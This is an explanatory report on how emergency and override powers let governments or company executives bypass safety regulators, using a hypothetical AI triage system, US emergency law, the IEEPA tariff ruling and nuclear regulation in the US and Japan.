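# Emergency and override powers over AI systems, and how they weaken or bypass oversight bodies

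## What it means to override a safety decision

Governments usually give an oversight body the task of judging whether a reactor, a drug or an aircraft is safe enough to use. An oversight body is a regulator, board, court or outside evaluator with a formal role in judging whether a system is safe or lawful. An override is a decision by someone else that replaces, suspends or reverses the body's decision, or that leaves the body out altogether. A president, a minister or a legislature usually makes this decision. In artificial intelligence, a company's management can also make it, because the leading developers have written safety rules for themselves and can depart from them.

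Several legal terms overlap with "override". A waiver is an official's decision to excuse one party from a requirement. A derogation, the usual term in European law, is a permitted departure from a rule in a particular case, normally for a limited time. An emergency power is a legal power to act faster or go further than the ordinary rules allow, after a finding that circumstances are exceptional. Many overrides involve no emergency, and some emergency powers belong to the regulator itself, which can use them without overriding anyone.

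### Permissive and restrictive overrides

A permissive override lets a system run even though it has failed the ordinary safety check or the check is unfinished. For example, under the EU's 2024 AI Act, national authorities may allow certain systems onto the market or into use for a limited period before the required assessment is complete. A restrictive override stops or limits a system without the ordinary procedure. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, and the company withdrew both models for everyone.

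A wrong permissive override exposes people to a system that should have stayed off, while a wrong restrictive one takes away a system they relied on. People can also be harmed when nobody has the power to stop a system, or nobody uses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. Perez also had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and the coding showed no stop in roughly eighty percent of them. Where someone could have stopped the system but did not, they lacked legal authority in some cases and technical means in others.

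### Five routes around a refusal

Suppose a country bars hospitals from using an AI system to sort emergency patients until a Health AI Board has approved it. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A developer applies, and the Board refuses because the system ranks adults well but misses too many cases of sepsis in children. The hospitals are overcrowded, the developer has contracts waiting, and the health minister wants the system running by winter.

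The minister might grant an exception that lets three named hospitals use the system for six months, while the rule stays in force for everyone else. In *Unrules*, a study of how US regulators lift obligations, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) call this a dispensation. An official can get nearly the same result without signing anything, by not enforcing the rule against those hospitals. US agencies don't need special authority from Congress to do this, because the Supreme Court treats the choice not to enforce as part of their ordinary discretion.

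The legislature can act more broadly, by suspending the approval requirement for two years or repealing it. The Board's finding about children is as true as before, but it no longer has any legal effect, and hospitals may also use rival products that the Board never examined. Lawmakers can also keep the rule but exempt one category from it, which Coglianese and colleagues call a carveout. In one of their examples, Congress exempted hydraulic fracturing from the Safe Drinking Water Act in 2005 after gas producers lobbied for it, although nobody had found the fluids safe to drink.

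If the statute provides for an appeal, the minister can reverse the decision itself by weighing the evidence in the Board's file differently and replacing the refusal with an approval. This is the easiest form of override to recognise, because two authorities have given opposite answers to the same question.

Acting under a different law is less conspicuous. A civil-defence statute might let the government requisition any equipment during a hospital crisis without involving the Board, so the minister who invokes it would have no refusal to overcome. The developer can try something similar by relabelling the product as appointment software and selling it under ordinary consumer law. In the US, the Secretary of Homeland Security used a 2005 act to waive more than two dozen laws, including those requiring environmental reviews, to speed construction of the border wall. Some sections of the wall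 later worsened flooding in the desert's rainy season, and officials had to leave gates open to let the water through.

Finally, the minister can change who sits on the Board. Two of its five seats fall vacant in the autumn, and the minister fills them with people who favour the system. The developer applies again with the same data, and the Board approves by three votes to two. Formally, there has been no override, because the Board made the decision. A court would have little to review. It is also hard for an outsider to say that anything improper happened, since governments are supposed to appoint regulators and a new member may honestly interpret the sepsis data differently.

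Similar overrides are possible inside companies. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on the tests a model must pass before further training or release. If the framework requires an internal committee's approval, the chief executive may be able to grant a one-time exception, rewrite the framework, overrule the committee or replace its members. Most of these routes can also be used to restrict an AI system. If the Board had approved the triage system, a minister who feared a cyberattack could have used the civil-defence statute to switch it off.

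### Why lawmakers want exceptions

Exceptions are an ordinary part of regulation, because people who write rules have to generalise and cannot foresee every case. The US government once had to amend its standards for child-resistant packaging so that adults could still open the bottles. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the radio spectrum, let Google run a motion sensor at higher power than its rules allowed, because it found little risk of interference and the sensor could help people with impaired movement or speech to control their devices. Coglianese and colleagues consider both exceptions appropriate. They searched US federal law by computer and counted about one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one.

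Emergencies are another reason for allowing overrides. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, notes in its recommendation *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that unforeseen events can make compliance impossible or impracticable. Delay can also do harm. If the triage system would save two patients a week and the remaining tests take half a year, about fifty patients would die during the wait who could have been saved. But if the system would cause two deaths a week, waiting would prevent about fifty deaths. The Board does not know which is true when it refuses, and it wants the tests to find out.

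So an override can be right. Suppose influenza fills the emergency rooms while a third of the nurses are off sick. The Board's objection concerned children, so a minister who allows the system to be used only for adults, and only until the outbreak ends, contradicts none of the Board's evidence and may well save lives. Regulators can also be too slow or mistaken, and there would be dangers too if nobody could correct them.

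### Why exceptions weaken rules

Exceptions become a problem once people expect them. In a version of the triage case with invented values, a properly tested system is worth 10 million to patients, but an untested one makes errors that reduce its value to 4 million. The developer earns 5 million from sales, and the tests would cost it 2 million.

| What happens | Patients | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
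| Developer runs the tests, Board approves | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Developer skips the tests, minister grants a waiver | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Developer skips the tests, refusal stands | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined payoff is highest when the developer runs the tests. If the developer arrives without them, however, a waiver yields 9 and a refusal yields nothing, so a minister who cares only about the public good grants the waiver. The developer can predict this, so it skips the tests and earns 5 instead of the 3 it would earn by running them. With these numbers, skipping is the better choice whenever the developer puts the chance of a waiver above 60 percent.

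Economists call this a commitment problem, and Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave it its general form. In their two-period model, x₁ and x₂ stand for what private parties do in each period, π₂ for the policy that officials choose in the second, and S for the welfare of society. Officials who choose the best π₂ when the time comes treat x₁ as settled. The best plan made at the outset also counts the effect of the expected policy on x₁, which adds this term to the calculation:

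(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the multiplication sign measures how much people's early decisions respond to the policy they expect, and the bracket measures what a change in those decisions is worth to society. Choosing the best policy day by day gives the best result only if one of the two is zero. Neither is zero in the triage example, because if refusal were certain, the developer would run the tests instead of skipping them, and that change is worth 4.

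The argument holds even if officials are far-sighted and honest. Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where society would rather have no houses. People would not build there if they believed the government would never build dams. But they know the government will protect any houses that exist, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* applies the same reasoning to bailouts, arguing that people who have seen the government rescue flood victims before will not believe it will refuse this time.

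A firm can exploit the problem deliberately. In *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, Gersbach and Glazer model companies that choose not to invest in compliance so that the regulator will have to abandon the rule. They show that an emissions tax may not solve this, but tradeable permits can. A refusal to approve an untested product is hardest to believe when the regulated firm is the only supplier, so competition can help. In the triage case, if a rival has already passed the tests, hospitals can buy its system and patients get the full 10, so the minister has no reason to settle for an untested product worth 4.

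An expiry date also changes the developer's payoffs. If the waiver lapses after half the sales period, a developer that never runs the tests earns 2.5, less than the 3 it would have earned by complying. This holds only if the developer does not expect a renewal.

Some real cases resemble the model, though less neatly. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, US officials had routinely granted exemptions from requirements on blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. They approved more exemptions days before the accident. Coglianese and colleagues say only that the exemptions appear to have contributed to the disaster. Their Clean Air Act example is closer to the commitment problem. Because Congress exempted existing plants from some pollution limits, owners had a reason to keep old plants running when new ones would have been cleaner.

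Officials who can grant exceptions can also hand them out as favours. In *Government by Waiver*, published in National Affairs, the legal scholar Richard Epstein argues that a firm whose survival depends on an official's goodwill will find it nearly impossible to oppose abuse by that official. This objection is separate from the commitment problem and would apply even if every firm prepared to comply.

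Both arguments leave room for exceptions. Kydland and Prescott note that their framework, though not mainly about uncertainty, can include it by making decisions depend on observable events. A rule can likewise provide in advance for an outbreak. The key difference between waivers is whether the applicant could have avoided needing one. A developer cannot cause an influenza outbreak, so a waiver confined to outbreaks gives it little reason to skip its tests, whereas a waiver for any developer that is not ready by the deadline rewards being unready.

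### Five questions about any override

How much a power weakens oversight depends largely on who can trigger it, what finding is required, how long it lasts, who reviews its use, and what the decision-maker must publish. For example, Senator Ted Cruz's bill, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), would let companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules to test AI products. The US Congress had not enacted it by February 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presented the bill as a way to let developers experiment "while still preserving accountability".

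When a regulator grants a waiver from its own rule, it still makes the safety judgement itself. Under Senator Cruz's AI sandbox bill, the agency in charge of the rule decides first, but a company that it turns down may appeal to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who can approve the waiver anyway. If the agency does not answer within 90 days, or 120 with an extension, the director must presume that it has no objection. The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the director's power to override agency heads, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025).

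Override powers differ in the finding they require. The Federal Communications Commission may waive any of its rules for "good cause", a test that excludes very little. ACUS advises agencies to consult the public and then set standards for waivers. Under the bill, the White House director would have to determine that the company's appeal sufficiently addresses the agency's concerns, but there would not have to be an emergency.

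ACUS recommends that agencies announce how long every waiver will last, even if it is indefinite. The bill's waivers would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, so a temporary waiver could last a decade. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach.

Review by a court or another body matters most when the override has already taken effect. Coglianese and colleagues find that US courts examine decisions to lift obligations less closely than decisions to impose them, and that people harmed by a waiver have more trouble getting into court. The bill opens agency decisions, renewals and revocations to judicial review, but it does not expressly list the director's decision on an appeal.

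If a minister admits a triage system during an outbreak without publishing reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the minister was responding to the outbreak or doing the system's maker a favour, and other developers cannot tell whether to expect the same treatment. ACUS recommends written, public explanations of individual waivers, as far as privacy and similar concerns permit. The bill would require the director to publish the criteria for judging risk and notice of any waiver that began with the director's own application.

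## How constitutions and statutes have tried to limit emergency powers

### The Roman dictatorship and Schmitt's objection

In the Roman Republic, the officials who declared an emergency could not take the emergency powers themselves. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, who served one-year terms, appoint a dictator. The consuls sometimes chose together and sometimes drew lots for the right to choose, but neither could choose himself. The dictator held vast military and police powers for at most six months, and nobody could renew the term. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years and reports that none overstayed his term. The Senate still controlled a dictator's money, and he could not start an offensive war.

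Roman consuls gave up power by declaring an emergency, which gave them a reason not to declare one unnecessarily. Under a similar rule, the health minister who wanted the untested triage system could declare a hospital emergency, but a political rival would then run the hospitals. Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, does not want to revive the dictatorship, because modern countries choose experienced politicians to lead them and he thinks it would be odd to replace a leader like Winston Churchill at the worst moment of a crisis.

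The German jurist Carl Schmitt, whom Ackerman calls a fascist thinker, denied that law could control emergencies at all. He wrote in *Political Theology* (1922), "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt reasoned that no law can describe in advance every danger a state may face, or what the state must do to survive it. Someone therefore has to decide, without a rule that settles the question, that normal conditions have ended. In his view, the law does not bind the person who decides this, whatever limits the constitution contains.

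This is a good argument against relying on a definition of "emergency", because somebody must still apply the definition. It is less persuasive against Rome's rules. The consuls could call almost anything a crisis, but they could not appoint themselves dictator, and people could tell when six months had passed without having to define an emergency. Such rules still depend on people obeying them. After winning civil wars, Sulla and Julius Caesar held the title of dictator with no six-month limit.

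### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ackerman expected similar attacks to occur occasionally for decades. He feared that politicians would respond to each one with repressive laws that outlasted the panic. He proposed instead a short state of emergency in which the government could detain suspects without the usual evidence, followed by a return to ordinary law.

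An expiry date with a vote on renewal does not guarantee a return to normal government, because governments usually have the majority they need to win the vote. In Israel, an emergency declared by parliament could last no more than a year, but a simple majority could keep renewing it indefinitely. When Ackerman wrote, the country had been under a state of emergency since its creation.

Under Ackerman's plan, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session and for two weeks if it was not. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority approved it for another two or three months. Each renewal after that would last two months. The first would need 60 percent of the vote, the second 70 percent, and all later ones 80 percent. The table applies these thresholds to a chamber of 100 members who all vote, 55 of them from the governing party.

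| Period | Votes to continue | Opposition votes the government needs | Votes that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None | None |
| Next two months | 51 | 0 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 | 5 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 | 15 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 25 | 21 |

From about the sixth month, the government needs more than half of the opposition to vote for each renewal of the emergency. If a bare majority were enough, the same government could keep renewing it until it lost an election.

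Ackerman expects the later votes to influence the government from the start, because a president who will soon need opponents' support has reason not to anger them. Legislators who fear looking weak after an attack can vote for the emergency once or twice and then oppose it. In his example, the emergency ends on a vote of 79 to 21. The government could not get around this by declaring a new emergency the next day, because the required majority would fall only ten points every two months.

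Ackerman's plan also gives the government a new reason for secrecy, since it could lose votes if wrongful arrests became known. He would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing party would pick one.

Voting rules do more to limit how long an emergency lasts than to limit what the government does to people during it. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, treats morality as the proposal's "blind spot" and begins with the preventive detention campaign that followed September 11.

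If a pandemic lasted two years, the rising majority requirement would let 21 of 100 members end the emergency powers while people were still dying. The other 79 could then pass ordinary laws, which takes only 51 votes, but 51 members could also write the emergency powers into permanent law. They could repeal the rising majority requirement too, if it rested on an ordinary statute. An American version would have this weakness, since Ackerman thought a constitutional amendment had no chance in the United States and suggested a statute. He also conceded that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks became too frequent. He wrote in The American Prospect that he had no stake in the exact numbers.

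### Doubts about legal limits

Oren Gross, another law professor, took a different approach in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He argued that when judges or legislators stretch the law to permit an emergency measure, later governments come to treat the stretched law as normal. He preferred that officials who believe they must break the law do so openly, then ask the public or the legislature to ratify what they did. If ratification fails, they face the usual penalties. In the triage case, the Board's refusal would remain the law, and the minister would switch the system on illegally, admit it in parliament and risk prosecution.

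Gross expects officials to hesitate because they cannot be sure of forgiveness. But people may judge the act while still frightened, and a majority may readily forgive harm to a minority. An official who expects forgiveness has little reason to hold back, which is the commitment problem again. Ackerman shares Gross's worry that emergency measures become normal law, but thinks new voting rules can reduce the danger if the system relies less on judges.

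Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that law or voting rules can do much to limit emergency powers. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislators and judges defer to the executive in a crisis because they know less and act more slowly. They think elections and public opinion restrain a president far more than statutes do. If they are right, Ackerman's legislature would get the votes it needed or change the rules in a crisis.

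*Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, compares countries to see whether the text of a constitution makes a difference in a disaster. They report that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. They scored constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gets, and used regressions to relate the scores to what happened after natural disasters. More people died in disasters of similar severity where the provisions gave the executive more power, and human rights suffered more where a government could declare an emergency more easily.

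Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect the result on deaths. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Comparing countries cannot establish the cause, because those that give their executives sweeping powers on paper may also have worse rescue services. Still, the results do not support the idea that stronger emergency powers save lives.

### The National Emergencies Act

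The US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, as Goitein notes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). Congress has granted them by statute, in roughly 150 provisions according to Chachko in *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*. In 1970 President Nixon used a Civil War-era law, the Feed and Forage Act, to justify funding military action in Cambodia, and the Senate began to catalogue the powers Congress had granted. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four old emergencies still in effect, including President Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Little recounts on History.com. The National Emergencies Act of 1976, which the House passed by 388 votes to 5, ended all four and set out a procedure for new ones.

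Under the National Emergencies Act, the president must declare an emergency, publish the declaration, send it to Congress and specify which statutory powers he intends to use. The Act does not define an emergency, though some of the statutes a declaration unlocks have their own tests. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets presidents block foreign transactions, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. This test has not been demanding. President Obama declared an IEEPA emergency over Venezuela in 2015, and a senior member of his staff then said that the United States did not believe Venezuela threatened its national security, according to the Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*.

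Each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires a notice but no vote. The 2024 notice continuing the September 11 emergency, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, gives the reason that "the terrorist threat continues". President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and President Trump renewed it in November 2025, according to Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The list also includes a second Iran emergency that technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House issued the renewal late. Presidents have kept renewing it since. An emergency over Russian uranium did expire under the yearly rule, but a new declaration had practically the same effect.

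The Act also requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months and vote on whether to end each emergency. Originally, simple majorities in both houses could end an emergency without the president's consent. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes of this kind because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. Congress then removed the vetoes from the affected statutes but did not take back the powers it had delegated. Congress must now pass a joint resolution to end an emergency. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house.

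If all 100 senators vote, 34 can keep an emergency in force against the other 66, whereas under Ackerman's plan 21 members could end one after six months against the other 79.

The change mattered in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Congress passed a resolution to end the emergency, but he vetoed it and Congress did not have the votes to override the veto. In 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency. *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, 2026) points out that he had already announced the emergency would end a month after that. The House had passed the resolution by 229 to 197, well short of two-thirds, so he could have vetoed it and kept the emergency going.

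Chachko counts 54 emergencies in force in 2026, up from 30 in 2013, while The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48. President Trump declared another in August 2026 over the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026). Before 2010, nearly all declarations concerned foreign affairs, such as terrorism and rival states, but Chachko counts 13 in the past five years that dealt with domestic or mixed matters, including supply chains and immigration.

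Congress could restore stronger control over emergencies by making them expire unless it votes to approve them. At present, if Congress does nothing, an emergency continues for as long as the president wants. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, argues that presidents have tried to turn these powers into blank checks. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that he and the legal scholar Joshua Braver propose short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by judges. A president could then no longer preserve an emergency with a veto. However, passing such a reform would require either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

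### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

With Congress in this position, opponents of an emergency measure usually have to go to court. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency, but it does not mention tariffs. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

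On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The six justices relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of the statute's words. They noted that Congress grants tariff powers explicitly and with careful limits, and that no earlier president had found such a power in IEEPA.

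Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices also applied the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of vast importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The government wanted an exception for emergency statutes, but Roberts refused, quoting a 1952 opinion that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only three justices joined this part, so it is not a holding of the Court. Justice Kagan and two colleagues agreed with the result but thought the doctrine unnecessary.

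The government argued that courts could not review the emergency declaration. The plaintiffs won without the Court deciding that question or whether trade deficits were really an emergency. According to the Brennan Center's list, President Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency on March 24, so IEEPA's other powers remained available to him.

Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The ruling therefore pushed the president to a statute that caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days, whereas the government had claimed that IEEPA limited neither the rate nor the duration. The decision came about a year after the first tariffs, and the customs agency expected to refund roughly $166 billion, Chachko reports. Refunds can repair much of the damage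 from an unlawful tax, but a court that overturned an unlawful safety waiver after a year could not undo the injuries it had caused.

The justices also disagreed about how easily Congress can take a power back. Justice Gorsuch argued that courts should hesitate to read doubtful statutes as granting power to the president, because the president's veto makes it almost impossible for Congress to take that power back. In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh answered that Congress can still put pressure on a president through funding, confirmations and oversight. Dreeben and colleagues side with Kavanaugh, citing the spending conditions that restricted President Obama's transfers of prisoners from Guantánamo Bay. The example supports them, but Congress had to threaten a government shutdown to get him to sign those conditions. For emergencies, the record since *Chadha* fits Gorsuch's account better.

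Chachko sees the tariff case as part of a wider trend. Courts traditionally deferred to presidents who invoked emergency statutes, but in recent years they have ruled against presidents of both parties. The Supreme Court blocked two COVID-19 measures, a nationwide ban on evictions and a vaccine mandate for large employers, and President Biden's student debt relief. These rulings are evidence against the most pessimistic version of Posner and Vermeule's argument. But most of these measures had little to do with a sudden danger, and judges may still defer when one arises.

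Chachko proposes a rule called "authority-matching" for future cases. When a president uses a broad emergency statute in a new way, a court should ask whether a narrower statute normally governs the subject. If so, it should presume that Congress did not intend presidents to use the emergency statute to bypass the narrower one. If the minister in the triage example relied on the civil-defence law, a court applying the rule would begin with the law that required the Board's approval, and the minister would have to overcome the presumption that it still applied. The rule would not help if the civil-defence law clearly included an override, which drafters could also include in the 2026 bills on emergency powers over AI.

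The tariff ruling also left presidents free to use IEEPA for its more usual purposes. The majority described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as ordinary uses of the Act, and declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. Orders against software can still fail because of an exception Congress wrote into the Act. In 2020, President Trump issued orders under IEEPA that would have effectively banned the apps TikTok and WeChat, but federal courts blocked the orders. The judges found that the Act's exception for "informational materials" covered platforms that host content.

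## Nuclear power, 1954 to 2026: emergency orders and the independence of the regulator

The tariff case depended on how much a broadly worded emergency statute allowed. Nuclear law is more specific about who has which powers. A civilian reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The president appoints the NRC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent. The NRC can stop a reactor without first holding a hearing, and the people running the reactor can break the terms of the licence to protect the public. If Congress declares war, the NRC can also suspend licences or order plants to run.

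### Orders that take effect immediately

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a company to change its operations, or suspend or revoke its licence. The company has 20 days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing. *§ 2.202 Orders*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), allows the NRC to make the order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was wilful. In 1987, for example, the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty.

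A company that wants the order lifted quickly must file a motion arguing that the NRC acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", and must attach affidavits or other evidence. NRC staff have five days to reply. The motion goes to a presiding officer, usually a panel of the NRC's own administrative judges, who may hear live witnesses but may not issue subpoenas or let the parties demand each other's documents. The company must produce evidence first, but the staff must persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and its urgency.

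The panel may not suspend the order while it considers the motion. If it sides with the company, the order stays in force until the commissioners act. If it sides with the staff, that is the agency's final decision on urgency, and the company's next step is to go to court.

Under these rules, whoever receives a mistaken order bears most of the harm it causes. In January 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from the nuclear industry for five years, effective immediately (NRC, *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders*, 2015). By the time an agency panel ruled in his favour in 2009, most of the five years had passed.

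The NRC had earlier held back from using this power at the same plant. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks at the top of the reactor vessel. The staff then agreed, without interference from any president, to let the plant run until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost of closing early.

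### When operators may break the licence

Because no licence can provide for every accident, NRC regulations, as published in the eCFR, let a plant's operators depart from the licence in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect public health and safety. They may do so only when no permitted action that would protect the public equally well is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure beforehand.

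The company must notify the NRC as soon as practical, and federal regulations (eCFR) require it to do so within one hour if it departs from the plant's technical specifications. It must also describe the departure in a later event report. The NRC therefore usually learns of the decision too late to refuse it, but in time to issue its own order.

Some companies thought that the manager in charge of an emergency needed a licensed operator's consent to give the approval. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff rejected this reading in a draft notice, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008). If more senior company officials are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's consent. This lets a manager with a wider view of the accident take charge, but it also means that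 an executive who has never run a reactor can decide alone.

### National security and war

A separate rule lets operators depart from the licence in a national security emergency, which either Congress or the president can establish. The departure must be immediately necessary to carry out national security objectives that the "national command authority" (the president and the defence secretary) has designated through the NRC. It need not serve a safety purpose. The president can therefore use this rule for a permissive override, although the instruction has to pass through the regulator.

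Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, is stricter about who can declare the emergency, because Congress must first declare war or a national emergency. The NRC may then suspend any licence if it judges this necessary for "the common defense and security". On a similar finding, it may also take back nuclear material or order a plant to operate, and the government must pay for any damage this causes. The section does not provide for payment to a company whose licence the NRC only suspends.

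Because the text names Congress, a president's declaration under the National Emergencies Act does not seem to be enough. Congress last declared war in 1942, twelve years before it passed the Atomic Energy Act.

### The prime minister's office at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the following days. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. In July 2012, the commission concluded that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

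The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity to the plant. The agency knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but did not order it to act. The commission described the relationship as regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that should supervise it.

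The commission also compared Japan with the United States. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC used an immediately effective order to make American plants prepare for losing large parts of a site to fire or explosion. Japan's regulator learned of these measures but did not pass them on to the companies. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted them.

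During the accident, the agency could not tell Prime Minister Naoto Kan what was happening at the plant, so his office began dealing with TEPCO directly. On the morning of March 12, workers were struggling to release steam from a reactor before the pressure broke its containment. Kan flew to the plant to find out why it was taking so long. The commission concluded that his visit took up the staff's time and confused the chain of command. It also found that TEPCO's headquarters, which should have been supporting the plant, instead relayed what the prime minister's office wanted.

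That evening the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, started pumping seawater into a reactor to cool it. A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office telephoned and told him to stop, because officials there were still discussing the idea. Without water the fuel would have become hotter. Yoshida quietly told his staff to carry on, then announced over a video link that he was stopping.

A manager in Yoshida's position at an American plant could have broken the terms of the licence without asking the government. The American rule would have helped him less against his own company, because the NRC staff interpreted it in 2008 as passing the decision up the chain of command.

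Kan's defenders point to March 15, when he went to TEPCO's headquarters, believing the company meant to abandon the plant, and told its executives that they could not. A private inquiry by the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation credited him for this. The Diet commission found that TEPCO had never planned a full withdrawal, and it blamed the misunderstanding largely on vague messages from the company's president. Still, if TEPCO had meant to leave, somebody would have needed the authority to stop it. The regulator's failure to do its own job also led Kan to intervene, and a ban on intervening would not have corrected that failure.

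### Japan's new regulator

In June 2012, shortly before the commission reported, the Diet passed a law creating a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The parties had argued over whether the prime minister should be able to direct the new authority in an emergency. The opposition, with Kan in mind, wanted to prevent this.

The compromise is in Article 20 of Japan's act on nuclear emergency preparedness. The prime minister heads the emergency headquarters and can order an evacuation or instruct ministries, local governments and nuclear companies. These powers do not cover judgments that the Authority must make solely on technical and expert knowledge to keep nuclear facilities safe. For example, the prime minister cannot overrule the Authority on whether seawater will damage a reactor.

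Releasing steam is harder to classify. Engineers can work out when the containment is likely to fail, but the steam may carry radioactive material over people who have not yet left. The exclusion covers only what the Authority must decide "solely" on technical grounds, so a prime minister could argue that it does not cover the timing of a release.

The Authority has shown that it can refuse approval in ordinary licensing. In November 2024 it rejected the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first rejection under the post-Fukushima standards. The government had more success in changing the law under which the Authority works. In 2023 the Diet moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the nuclear safety law to a law that the economy ministry administers. The Authority had voted four to one for new checks on ageing reactors to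 go with this plan. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari dissented, objecting that no new scientific finding justified the change.

Japan had agreed by treaty to keep its nuclear regulator separate long before 2011. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires each member country to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Japan was already a member when it put its safety agency inside the economy ministry in 2001. The convention relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and sets no penalty for failing to comply.

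The United States had separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion earlier. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed civilian reactors. Congress abolished it in 1974, gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and gave development to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

### Executive Order 14300

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) states that the country authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, but that only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC for charging applicants by the hour and for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard to the drawbacks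 of having less nuclear power.
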